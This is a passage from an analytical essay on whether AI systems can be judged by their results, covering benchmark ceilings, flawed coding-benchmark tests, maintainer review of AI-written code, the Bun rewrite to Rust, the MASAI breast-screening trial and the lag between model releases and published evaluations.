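Alexander next raises conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score by results, because if the Democrats lose, nobody will see what the market would have done had they won. The government with its dam has the same difficulty. This difficulty matters more than the remaining fraction of a point on ordinary questions, because people usually want forecasts to help them choose between actions.

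### Proteins that bind or don't

Laboratory tests can show whether some of an AI system's proposals work. For example, a biologist may want a new protein that binds to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. Experts cannot reliably tell from a design whether the protein will bind, but a laboratory can make it, mix it with the target and measure whether it binds within weeks. The share of designs that bind is called the *hit rate*.

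In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published tests of RFdiffusion, an AI program that generates protein structures. The researchers made fewer than a hundred designs for each of five targets, and 19% bound to their target. Their previous method, which relied on physical energy calculations, had a hit rate roughly a hundred times lower on the same targets. A year later Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProteo system had hit rates between 9% and 88% on seven targets and no hits on an eighth.

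The range on those seven targets shows why a hit rate means little without a comparison. An easy target or a generous definition of binding can make a mediocre method look excellent. The result from Baker's laboratory is persuasive mainly because the old and new methods were tested on the same targets and the difference was very large. It is evidence of skill at designing proteins that bind, but a useful medicine must also work in patients, and trials to establish that take years.

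### Where the measures stop rising

Hit rates cannot go above 100%, so once nearly every protein design binds, researchers need another measurement, such as how tightly the proteins bind, to tell whether the next method is better. Contests for schoolchildren and students have already reached a similar limit. Manheim observes that AI systems now get perfect scores on some of the hardest mathematics and programming contests, as the best humans sometimes do. Perfect scores cannot distinguish between two contestants, even if one could have solved far harder problems.

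Mistakes in an answer key can lower this ceiling. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for AI systems, contain errors. If the key rejected the right answer to all of these, a system that knew everything would score 93.5%. Leading models have scored above 90% for some time, so the exam can hardly distinguish them. Evaluators respond by writing harder exams, which works only as long as somebody can write the questions and knows the answers.

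Chess automatically becomes a harder test as the opponents improve, but probably only up to a limit. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, two near-perfect engines would draw almost every game, and the Elo formula would give them nearly equal ratings. Tournament organisers have delayed this problem by starting games from positions that favour one side and having each engine play each side once.

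The speed limits that Manheim mentioned put a ceiling on how much of a self-driving car's ability a test can measure. Testing the cars at higher speeds would show more of their ability but would endanger people. A better scoring rule would not help with this kind of ceiling.

Nobody knows how low a forecasting score can go. The expected Brier score includes the term q(1 − q), where q is the event's true probability, and no amount of skill can remove it. Even a perfect forecaster would average 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin. The ForecastBench figures imply that superforecasters scored about 0.085. If the unavoidable part of that score were 0.08, they would already be almost perfect, but if it were 0.02, AI systems could still become far better than any human. The institute thinks there may be room to improve on the superforecasters, but nobody can tell how much from today's scores.

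Weather measurements have a similar limit, because instruments are imprecise. Rasp and colleagues found so much noise in wind readings that the error was high even for forecasts a few hours ahead, and grew comparatively little after that. With that much noise, even a perfect wind forecast would appear wrong. A model can also improve in ways that the usual scores don't reflect. Clare and colleagues report that the new version of AIFS represents rising and sinking air in the tropics much more realistically, but that this did not directly improve its scores. They found the improvement by examining the circulation itself, which takes an expert who knows what it should look like.

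The first premise therefore holds up to a level of ability that depends on the task. Results can reveal greater ability well past the human level in chess and, so far, in weather forecasting. In a contest with a maximum score, they may stop doing so at about the level of the best humans, which is also where experts' grades become unreliable.

### What these cases share

| Case | What decides the result | Wait for a result | Number of results | Rival on the same task |
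|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules of the game | Minutes to hours | As many games as testers want | The opponent |
| Weather | Instruments and satellites | Hours to 15 days | About 730 forecasts a year, at many places | Physics-based models, human forecasters |
| World events | Criteria published with the question | Days to months | About 100 shared questions in a Metaculus tournament | Professional forecasters |
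| Protein design | A binding test | Weeks | Up to about 100 designs per target | Earlier design methods |

In each case people decide what counts as success before they see the result, and mistakes do little harm. A lost game or a protein that fails to bind hurts nobody, and researchers can score an experimental forecast without issuing it to the public.

A forecast can be scored even if nobody acts on it, so its score is not an outcome in the strict sense. An accurate hurricane track produces an outcome when a family leaves the coast because of it. Whether they get away safely also depends on when they heard the warning, whether they believed it and how much traffic was on the road.

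## Who decides that a result is a success: the case of software

Software can succeed or fail in several ways, and different people judge each one. Anyone, it seems, can tell whether a program runs or crashes, and Wei used software to support the second premise, that people can recognise a good result without understanding how the system reached it. But code that works today may fail for a different user tomorrow, or be so tangled that nobody can safely change it next year.

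A user of pylint, a tool that analyses Python programs, complained that its diagrams ignored *type hints*, notes about what kind of value a variable holds. Suppose an AI agent writes the missing feature. Its code might pass the tests, satisfy the project's maintainers, run on users' computers and, a year later, become the basis for another feature.

### Passing the tests

SWE-bench, the collection from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, turns real complaints like this one into tasks. The agent receives the complaint and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a change. A computer then runs tests that the agent has never seen. Some check the new feature, and others check that existing features still work. These automated tests determine whether the change succeeds, but developers set the standard, because they wrote most of the tests to check one particular fix.

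In the pylint case, the developers' fix included a new function called "get_annotation", and their tests use it by that name, which does not appear in the complaint. An agent could make the diagrams show type hints perfectly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this case and an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the full set of 500). Most often, the tests required details that the description did not specify. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient.

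OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Some have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, whereas a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%. The engineers also counted more broken tasks, 249 compared with the agents' 200. Tests can therefore pass bad fixes or fail good ones even when nobody is trying to game them, and experts are needed to find these errors.

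### Acceptance by maintainers

Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of maintainers' decisions with SWE-bench Verified's automatic scores. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes as they would in their normal work, without being told whether a person or an AI wrote each one. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

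METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

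Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the original problem even though they had passed the tests. The mix of these faults varied between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had only one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a change after the maintainers comment on it. Later models may do better. Acceptance rates appeared to rise more slowly than test scores, but the difference was small and uncertain when METR looked only at the best model of each period. The maintainers lacked the projects' usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the human changes. METR assumed that the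 maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. However, if overly strict tests are as common as OpenAI's audit suggests, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which the projects had accepted before, so in about a third of cases two reviews of the same code had opposite outcomes. Much of the disagreement was about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. Still, acceptance is an expert's opinion of an output. If an agent became a far better programmer than the maintainers, they might reject its best designs, as a grandmaster might dislike a chess engine's best move.

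Maintainers can also accept bad code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic checker over 1,210 AI-written bug fixes that projects had accepted, and concluded that acceptance does not reliably reflect code quality. The checker found some bugs, but it mostly flagged poor style or structure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 22.7% of the problems that such checkers attribute to AI agents were still in the latest version of the project, though those problems may never have affected a user.

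### What happens in use

Once people use the new pylint feature, their complaints and crashes are evidence of how well it works. Researchers who study thousands of projects rarely see these directly, so they look for signs of them in the record of later code changes.

A later bug fix is one trace that a faulty change can leave. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) searched developers' notes for words such as "fix" and "crash", then linked each repair to the change that had caused the bug. Using this crude method, it found that human changes were slightly more likely than AI changes to have introduced a bug.

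Another real-world measure is how long code lasts. GitClear, a company that analyses software projects, reported that as AI assistants spread, developers reverted or rewrote a growing share of code within two weeks. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested whether AI-written code is unusually short-lived. The study followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects for at least five months and calculated a *hazard ratio*, which compares how likely AI and human lines are to be modified at any given moment. When every accepted change counted equally, the ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so AI code lasted longer. When every line counted equally, the difference was not statistically significant.

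The share of code that counts as short-lived depends on whether it is measured by lines or by changes. In their example, people make 100 changes, one of 10,000 lines and 99 of ten lines each, and somebody reformats the big one a week later. That makes 91% of the human code short-lived by lines, but only 1% by changes.

Other studies had reached conflicting conclusions, so Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reanalysed the same projects in 88 defensible ways. Code from agents that work under a developer's direction, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted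 for one edit often changing many lines in a project, only 3 of the 22 showed this, about as many as with randomly shuffled labels. Comparisons within the same project showed no difference.

The reanalysis also tested ways to determine why developers had modified the code. Rules based on keywords agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored about 0.7, roughly as well as two people agree with each other. Developers appeared to modify Devin's code for different reasons than human code only when the keyword rules were used, so that difference probably came from the rules.

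Even a perfect measure of how long code survives would not show whether it succeeded. A line may last because it works, because nobody uses it, or because developers are afraid to change it. Developers also often rewrite good code to add a feature. The accepted changes date from before August 2025, so they come from much older agents than today's. These studies give good reason to doubt that AI code was disposable, but bug fixes and line counts provide little evidence about outages, which can harm users far more than a rewritten line.

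### Copying a program that already works

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves, and their mistakes had repeatedly caused leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically.

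The result was a change of more than a million lines. Sumner, who created Bun, read much of the code and had other copies of Claude look for errors, but nobody could review all of it closely. The new program was supposed to do the same things as the old one, so the old one served as the standard. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they could run on both versions. On Linux they made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner accepted the translation once every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none had been skipped.

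Nineteen known faults still got through, all of which the team has since fixed. One cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. Another added a stray letter to the name of a package, so that "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr". Anyone could see that this was wrong, but no test checked for it. Another test counted a limitation of the old program as a success. It passed only if Bun gave up on an extremely deeply nested file, and the Rust version failed it because it could read the file.

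Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has run on the new version of Bun since 17 June. According to Sumner, it started 10% faster on Linux, and otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found signs of a Bun version not yet on general release in a personal copy of Claude Code. Prisma, a database company, had memory leaks and lost connections with the old version. It tested the new one under the same conditions and reports that the problems were gone. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and Prisma launched a product on the new version, so neither is neutral. But Prisma knew which failures to look for and could check whether they had stopped without judging the Rust code.

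The general release, Bun 1.4, followed in August with fixes for over 2,900 issues since version 1.3.0. In September, Bun 1.4.1 fixed another 202. Bun 1.4.2 then fixed a hang, some rare crashes, and two bugs introduced in 1.4.1, one of which stopped some programs from loading. These totals are weak evidence about the translation because they include old bugs and bugs in new features, and they rise when more people use Bun or the team looks harder for bugs. Memory measurements are more informative. After building the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes and the new one 609.

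The record so far supports Sumner's decision to trust the tests, but few projects could copy it. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the method needs an extremely thorough set of tests and an engineer who knows the code well. A new kind of program has no predecessor to match, so somebody has to decide what it should do.

### Whether the code is still easy to change

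Code can work for every user and still make the next feature harder to build. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* by removing functions from existing programs and having AI agents write them again. The researchers kept only the versions that passed all tests of existing features. They then gave the agents another task, starting once from the AI-written functions and once from the human originals.

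In 12 of 16 comparisons, the agents solved fewer of the further tasks when they started from AI code. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points, though a few comparisons had as few as 16 tasks. The usual measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the difference. Subtle changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained it better. The tests had found no difference between the two versions, and one appeared only when the agents tried to build on them.

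Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents 100 chains of three tasks from real projects. They ran each later task twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, mostly because two-thirds of the agents' starting versions already failed some of those tests. Where the earlier work passed every test and had not already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1.

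Pan and colleagues conclude that the main burden is uncorrected bugs, and that the structure of AI code does little harm. This is encouraging because tests can catch bugs, but it is hard to reconcile with the gap Patel and colleagues found in code that had passed its tests. The two groups used different models, tasks and tests, and any of these could explain the disagreement. In both studies, AI agents also made the later changes, with no year of real use in between, so the results don't show how hard a human would find the code to change.

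### Looking at the work behind the result

Because passing a test leaves so much open, it may help to examine how the agent worked. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this adds when the visible result and the cost are already known. It uses 1,255 attempts by small AI models to write a test that would detect a known bug. The visible result was whether the test ran and whether it failed on the faulty program. The hidden result was whether the test passed once the bug was fixed, passed again on a second run, and still failed on the faulty program after an unrelated change. Of the 722 tests that failed on the faulty program, only 208 met all the hidden conditions. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the bug.

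AI judges then read a log of each attempt and scored the quality of the work without knowing the result. Yan and colleagues measured how well different kinds of information separated good tests from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The visible result and the cost together reached 0.826. Adding scores from the largest judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, raised this by 0.050 (interval 0.013 to 0.095). Scores from four judges with 14 billion parameters or fewer made no detectable difference.

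Simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run its own test, gave most of the same information. The largest judge was most useful among the 722 tests that had produced the right visible result. Tests with an above-average score for the work met the hidden standard 42.0% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the rest. This modestly supports Ought's view that the process deserves attention. However, the evidence comes from small models on one kind of task, and 91% of the successes were in two projects. It also offers little reassurance about agents whose work no available judge can follow.

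### Do results need expert judges after all?

These cases still relied on experts. Developers wrote the tests, engineers found the faults in them, and researchers chose the statistical methods that determined the verdict on Devin. A critic can reasonably object that judging by results only moves expert judgment to the choice of what counts as a result.

The objection is right that the choice takes expertise, but the people who write a test use that expertise to decide what the program should do, and can then apply the same standard to any number of systems. They can set the standard in advance, publish it and correct it when somebody finds a mistake. A maintainer who reviews code has to judge each change separately, and may be unable to follow a very unusual one. Bun's developers didn't need to anticipate how Claude would write the Rust version to write tests for it.

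Defenders also reply that a result is easier to judge than how it was reached. Prisma's experience and the stray letter in "oxfmtr" support this. The audits of SWE-bench support it much less, because five or six engineers had to study each task to decide whether its tests were fair. Specifying what a correct change must do can take nearly as much knowledge as making the change.

The reply is much stronger for failures than for successes. Users can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, but they can't conclude that it works just because nothing has gone wrong yet. Somebody has to think of the other ways it could fail and check for them before calling it a success. The second premise therefore holds for software to the extent that users can see its failures.

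Success is hardest to judge in security, because a program with a hidden weakness can work perfectly for every user and pass every test its developers thought to write. If an AI system understands security better than any human, experts may not find the weakness by reading the code either. A break-in would reveal it, but could come years after the agent that wrote the code has been replaced.

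## Slow results and fast model releases

*Outcome lag* is the time between a system's output and the moment anyone can observe its outcome. For a hidden weakness in a program, the lag can last until a break-in exposes it. The lag is a few minutes for a program that crashes on launch, days for a weather forecast and often months for an election forecast. It takes about two years to learn which cancers a round of breast screening missed, and a new drug needs several years of trials.

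AI developers release new models every few months. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) lists models that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released or announced in the twelve weeks to 16 July 2026.

The third premise is that results arrive in time to be useful. Whether they do depends on who needs them. A hospital that intends to use one system for ten years can wait two years for evidence about it. But two years is too long for someone who wants to know how good the best current systems are, because developers will have replaced those systems several times by then.

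### Nearly five years of breast screening

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, shows what takes time in measuring real-world results. It enrolled women from 12 April 2021 to 7 December 2022. In the AI group, the AI system Transpara 1.7 scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. The investigators published the results in three stages.

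| Published | Women enrolled | Measurement | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 80,033 | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| August 2023 | 80,033 | Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| March 2025 | 105,934 | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| January 2026 | 105,934 | Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
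| January 2026 | 105,934 | Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| January 2026 | 105,934 | Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators had planned the first stage as a safety check once 80,000 women had enrolled. To pass, screening had to find cancer in more than 3 of every 1,000 women in the AI group. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported twice that rate, with 44.3% fewer readings. Screening found more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). At that point, the trial had shown that AI saved a great deal of work and had given no sign that it missed more cancers.

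The second stage covered everyone enrolled. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers found with AI and 262 without. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and false alarms did not rise significantly.

Measuring the main outcome, interval cancers, required two years of follow-up after the last women were scanned. BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, gives 7 December 2024 as the end of that period. Gommers and colleagues published the results almost 14 months later. The ratio of 0.88 did not establish whether AI had prevented any interval cancers.

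The trial took about 58 months: 20 for enrolment, 24 for the final wait for outcomes, and 14 for analysis and publication. With more clinics and a quicker journal, the investigators might have finished in three years, but they would still have had to wait two years to measure two-year outcomes.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of Transpara, 2.1, became available to clinics in December 2024, the same month that MASAI's follow-up ended. ScienceBlog reports that several Swedish and Danish screening programmes had introduced AI before the trial's result was available, largely because they were short of staff. They can still reverse that decision.

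Even the final figures don't show how many of the extra cancers found with AI would ever have surfaced without screening. *Sensitivity* here means the share of all the cancers diagnosed at screening or in the following two years that screening caught. It was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Women were randomly assigned to two groups of nearly equal size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Unless luck played a large part, most of the extra cancers would have surfaced after the two years or never. Finding the first kind early gives women valuable time, while finding the second kind is overdiagnosis, but both raise sensitivity.

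Hernström and colleagues provide some evidence against the more pessimistic reading. About half of the additional early growths in the milk ducts were of the highest grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to cause harm. Still, only longer follow-up can settle the question. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Lång says studies of these women's future screening rounds will help show the long-term benefits and risks.

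### A drug with years still to go

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used one AI program to choose the protein the drug acts on and another to design the molecule. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large kind that companies usually need before applying for approval.

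An earlier trial lasted 12 weeks and measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out after a full breath. According to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on a placebo. Such early measurements save time if they predict how patients will do in the long run. The new trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks each, so it could not have finished before September 2027 even if all had started on the first day. Its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

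The molecule will not change during those years, so the result will be as useful to patients and doctors in 2030 as it would be today. It will be much less useful for judging how good AI is at designing drugs by then, because the software that designed the molecule will be many years old. One drug also can't show how often that software succeeds.

### How old the models in published studies are

*Evaluation lag* is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that evaluates it. It includes any outcome lag and the time researchers take to choose a model, recruit participants, analyse the data and get through peer review.

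Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the lag between the release of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the publication of medical studies that used it. They searched the titles and abstracts of 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026 for model names, and could calculate a lag for 5,775. When a study named several models, they counted from the release of the newest. The average lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

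Some increase in the lag was inevitable, because a model that its developer has stopped updating gets one quarter older every quarter, and researchers may still be using it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the average lag would have risen to 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept to the mix of models they used in 2023. Researchers offset about 56% of that increase by moving to newer models, but they didn't move fast enough to keep the lag constant.

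Only 84 of the publications were randomised trials, which provide the strongest evidence. Among the trials that named a model, the median trial studied a model released 21 months earlier. For preprints, which researchers post before peer review, the median was three months.

Iacono found a similar pattern in 40 studies from the year to July 2026, chosen to cover a wide variety of tasks. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days when the study appeared (395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints). One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, and the newest model in that paper was already about 287 days old. Because Iacono selected the studies by hand, these figures don't describe the field as a whole, but they fit the much larger survey.

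Age is an imperfect guide to how far behind a model is, because companies often release a strong model and a cheaper, weaker one at about the same time. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) therefore measured ability using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each study, the paper compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

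Across 12,668 papers on medicine, law, programming, education, science and other subjects, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4.07 points a year. The most common model in papers from early 2026 was GPT-4o, which was also used in a trial at clinics in Kenya.

The gap was positive and growing under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried, but its size is much less certain. Fewer than a fifth of the papers they could read in full gave a test date, and for the rest they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. In the 746 papers that stated a date and had a scored model, the median was 3.52, though papers that state a date may also differ from the others in the models they use.

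### Slow trials or old choices

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the lag in randomised trials comes mainly from the choice of model rather than the time trials take. Of the trials that named a model, 62% studied one from a family with no new release since before 2024, compared with 16% of preprints. Many studies of all kinds used GPT-3.5 or named only "ChatGPT", and their median lag was eight quarters. Among studies of model families still in development, the lag for trials differed from that for other studies by only 0.02 quarters (confidence interval −0.50 to 0.55).

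If this is right, researchers can choose a newer model without making a trial less rigorous. But the comparison includes only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues say it does not rule out some effect of slow research.

The way they measured lag is a more serious problem. They credited each study with the latest release in the model's family at the time of publication, regardless of which release the researchers had used. Half of the 22 trials named GPT-4. A trial that tested the original GPT-4 in 2023 and took two years to publish would get the same lag as one that tested the newest GPT-4 a month before publication. The method therefore hides much of the delay it needs to detect. It also counts a trial as studying a discontinued model if the researchers chose a version of ChatGPT when it was new and the developer discontinued it before they finished. Researchers probably do choose models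 that are already old, but this comparison can't show that slow research matters less.

Gringras and Salahshoor offer separate evidence that researchers' choices matter. They measure the gap at the time of the test, so peer review can't have caused it. They also found 4,014 papers whose researchers could have used a more capable model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one they tested. In 2,588 of these, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo although GPT-4 was available. These counts again depend partly on assumed dates, and Gringras and Salahshoor don't try to separate the effects of cost, limited access and delay.

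How much each cause contributes must also depend on the outcome being measured. A trial that asks doctors to diagnose written cases with and without a chatbot can collect its answers within days, so if the model is old by publication, usually either the researchers chose an old one or the journal was slow to publish. In MASAI, choosing a newer version would have made little difference, because even one released on the day enrolment began would have been nearly five years old when the main results came out.

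### Trials that can change models

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers either commit to the newest available model when they register a trial or design the trial so that they can replace the model during it. A breast screening trial of the second kind would randomly assign women to screening with or without AI, and the hospital would update the AI whenever a new version passed a test agreed in advance. The control group would continue throughout, so a change in the women or the scanners would affect both groups.

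Such a trial measures whether a policy of using up-to-date AI is better than using none. This is closer to the decision most hospitals face than a result for version 1.7 alone would be. But the result is an average over versions, so a good version could hide a bad one. Measuring each version separately requires many more patients. If MASAI had switched versions halfway and each half had shown the same ratio of 0.88, the confidence interval for each version would have run from about 0.58 to 1.34. Neither version would then have met the trial's standard of being no more than 20% worse than screening without AI.

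The investigators would also have to record which version of the model each patient received. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model also gave its version, date of use or settings. This share was lower than for any other kind of experiment or observational study they examined. Some of the remaining trials may have given these details in their full text, which the researchers did not search.

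A continuous trial would go further and never stop enrolling. The National Cancer Institute lists a US trial at two university centres that comes close to this. PaidTrials' *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* explains that a computer randomly switches the AI on or off for each examination. Women who return in the second year of recruitment are randomised again. A hospital that did this permanently could start testing every new version of the AI on the day it arrived, without setting up a new trial or recruiting participants specially.

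This would remove much of the delay before and after the wait for outcomes, but it can't shorten the wait itself. In December 2026, the hospital would have two-year results only for the versions it was using in December 2024. Repeated draws also make slow outcomes harder to interpret. If a woman has one scan with AI and the next without, and a cancer appears a year later, either reading could have missed it. The design works better for results that arrive within weeks, such as the number of women called back and how many of them have cancer.

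### Keeping the old model

A hospital can also avoid the problem by continuing to use the version that the trial tested. It misses any later improvements but keeps a system with a known record. This is a reasonable choice for a screening programme, but nobody learns from it how good the newest system is.

Researchers need old models too, because the simplest way to connect an old result with a new model is to run the old and new models on the same cases, but many old models will not be available. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 5,242 papers that named a specific model and counted each pairing of a model and a paper. In about 42% of these pairings, the developer had withdrawn the model before the paper came out or was due to withdraw it within two years. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in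 June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after the retirement.

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend reporting the exact version of a model. For work that others may need to repeat years later, they prefer models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Researchers can store the weights alongside the paper and run the same model indefinitely. More than three-quarters of the cases involved commercial models without published weights. A company can change such a model without telling anyone, so a model still sold under the same name may not be the one in the study.

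Publishing a model's weights has disadvantages for the developer, and many of the most capable models are commercial. A company could keep a retired model available to researchers without publishing its weights, though somebody would have to pay for the computers to run it.

### What an old result shows about a new model

Larsen and colleagues ran two versions of Transpara, the one used in MASAI and its successor, on the same 117,709 Norwegian scans, taken between 2009 and 2018. Radiologists had found 737 cancers on these scans, and another 200 had appeared between screenings. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found, and the new version to 93.5%. Of the cancers that appeared between screenings, the old version gave the top score to 45.0% and the new version to 44.5%.

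The number of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, but the two versions did not always choose the same ones. Both gave it to 66, the old version alone to another 24, and the new version alone to another 23. The new version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 healthy women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, compared with 774 for the old version. An update that is better on average can therefore be worse for some patients.

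This comparison required no new patients or waiting, and it makes parts of MASAI's result more useful. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the new version might find even more cancers at screening than the trial reported. There is less reason to expect an improvement in interval cancers, MASAI's main outcome. But the scans all came from one manufacturer's machines, and old scans can't show how radiologists would respond to the new version's scores.

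MASAI's finding about workload should hold for longer, because it follows almost entirely from the rule for reading scans. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 10.1% of the Norwegian scans. If two radiologists read those and one reads the rest, each scan gets an average of 1.101 readings instead of 2, a saving of about 45%. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 10.7%, which also saves about 45%. Any later version that gives the top score to about a tenth of scans will save about as much work, whether or not it picks the right ones. A finding about the method can therefore apply to later versions, but only if the benefit comes from the method rather than from a particular version.

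Iacono proposes sorting findings by how quickly new models are likely to overturn them. Scores, rankings and claims that AI can or can't do something go out of date fastest. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the programming tasks and GPT-5 solved 74.9%, though the two tests used different prompts and tools. Findings about how people learn from AI, trust it or fit it into their work often last longer. Nobody has yet tested whether this scheme predicts when evidence expires, but researchers could guard against outdated results with little extra work by rerunning only the part of a study that a better model might change, such as the cases the old model failed. Only three of Iacono's 40 studies clearly repeated any of their tests with a newer model.

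Old successes are usually more informative than old failures. If a model from 2024 could do a task reliably, a much stronger model from the same developer probably can too, unless the developer traded that ability for another. If the old model failed, the new one may or may not fail too. Many papers ignore this difference. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A reader who sees that "AI" failed at diagnosis may not realise that the study used a cheap model from two years earlier. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any studies, so they do not know how many conclusions would change.

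A model can also lose accuracy because of changes outside it, as the weather model AIFS did when it took its starting conditions from an updated system. The same could happen to a diagnostic system when a hospital buys new scanners, so the system needs occasional checks after a successful trial, even if the hospital never updates the AI.

Stored cases and old trials are least useful when a new model recommends a treatment that none of the patients received. This is the same difficulty with untried advice that Manheim raised. Doctors would have to give the treatment to some patients and wait for the outcome.

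## Early measurements used in place of final results

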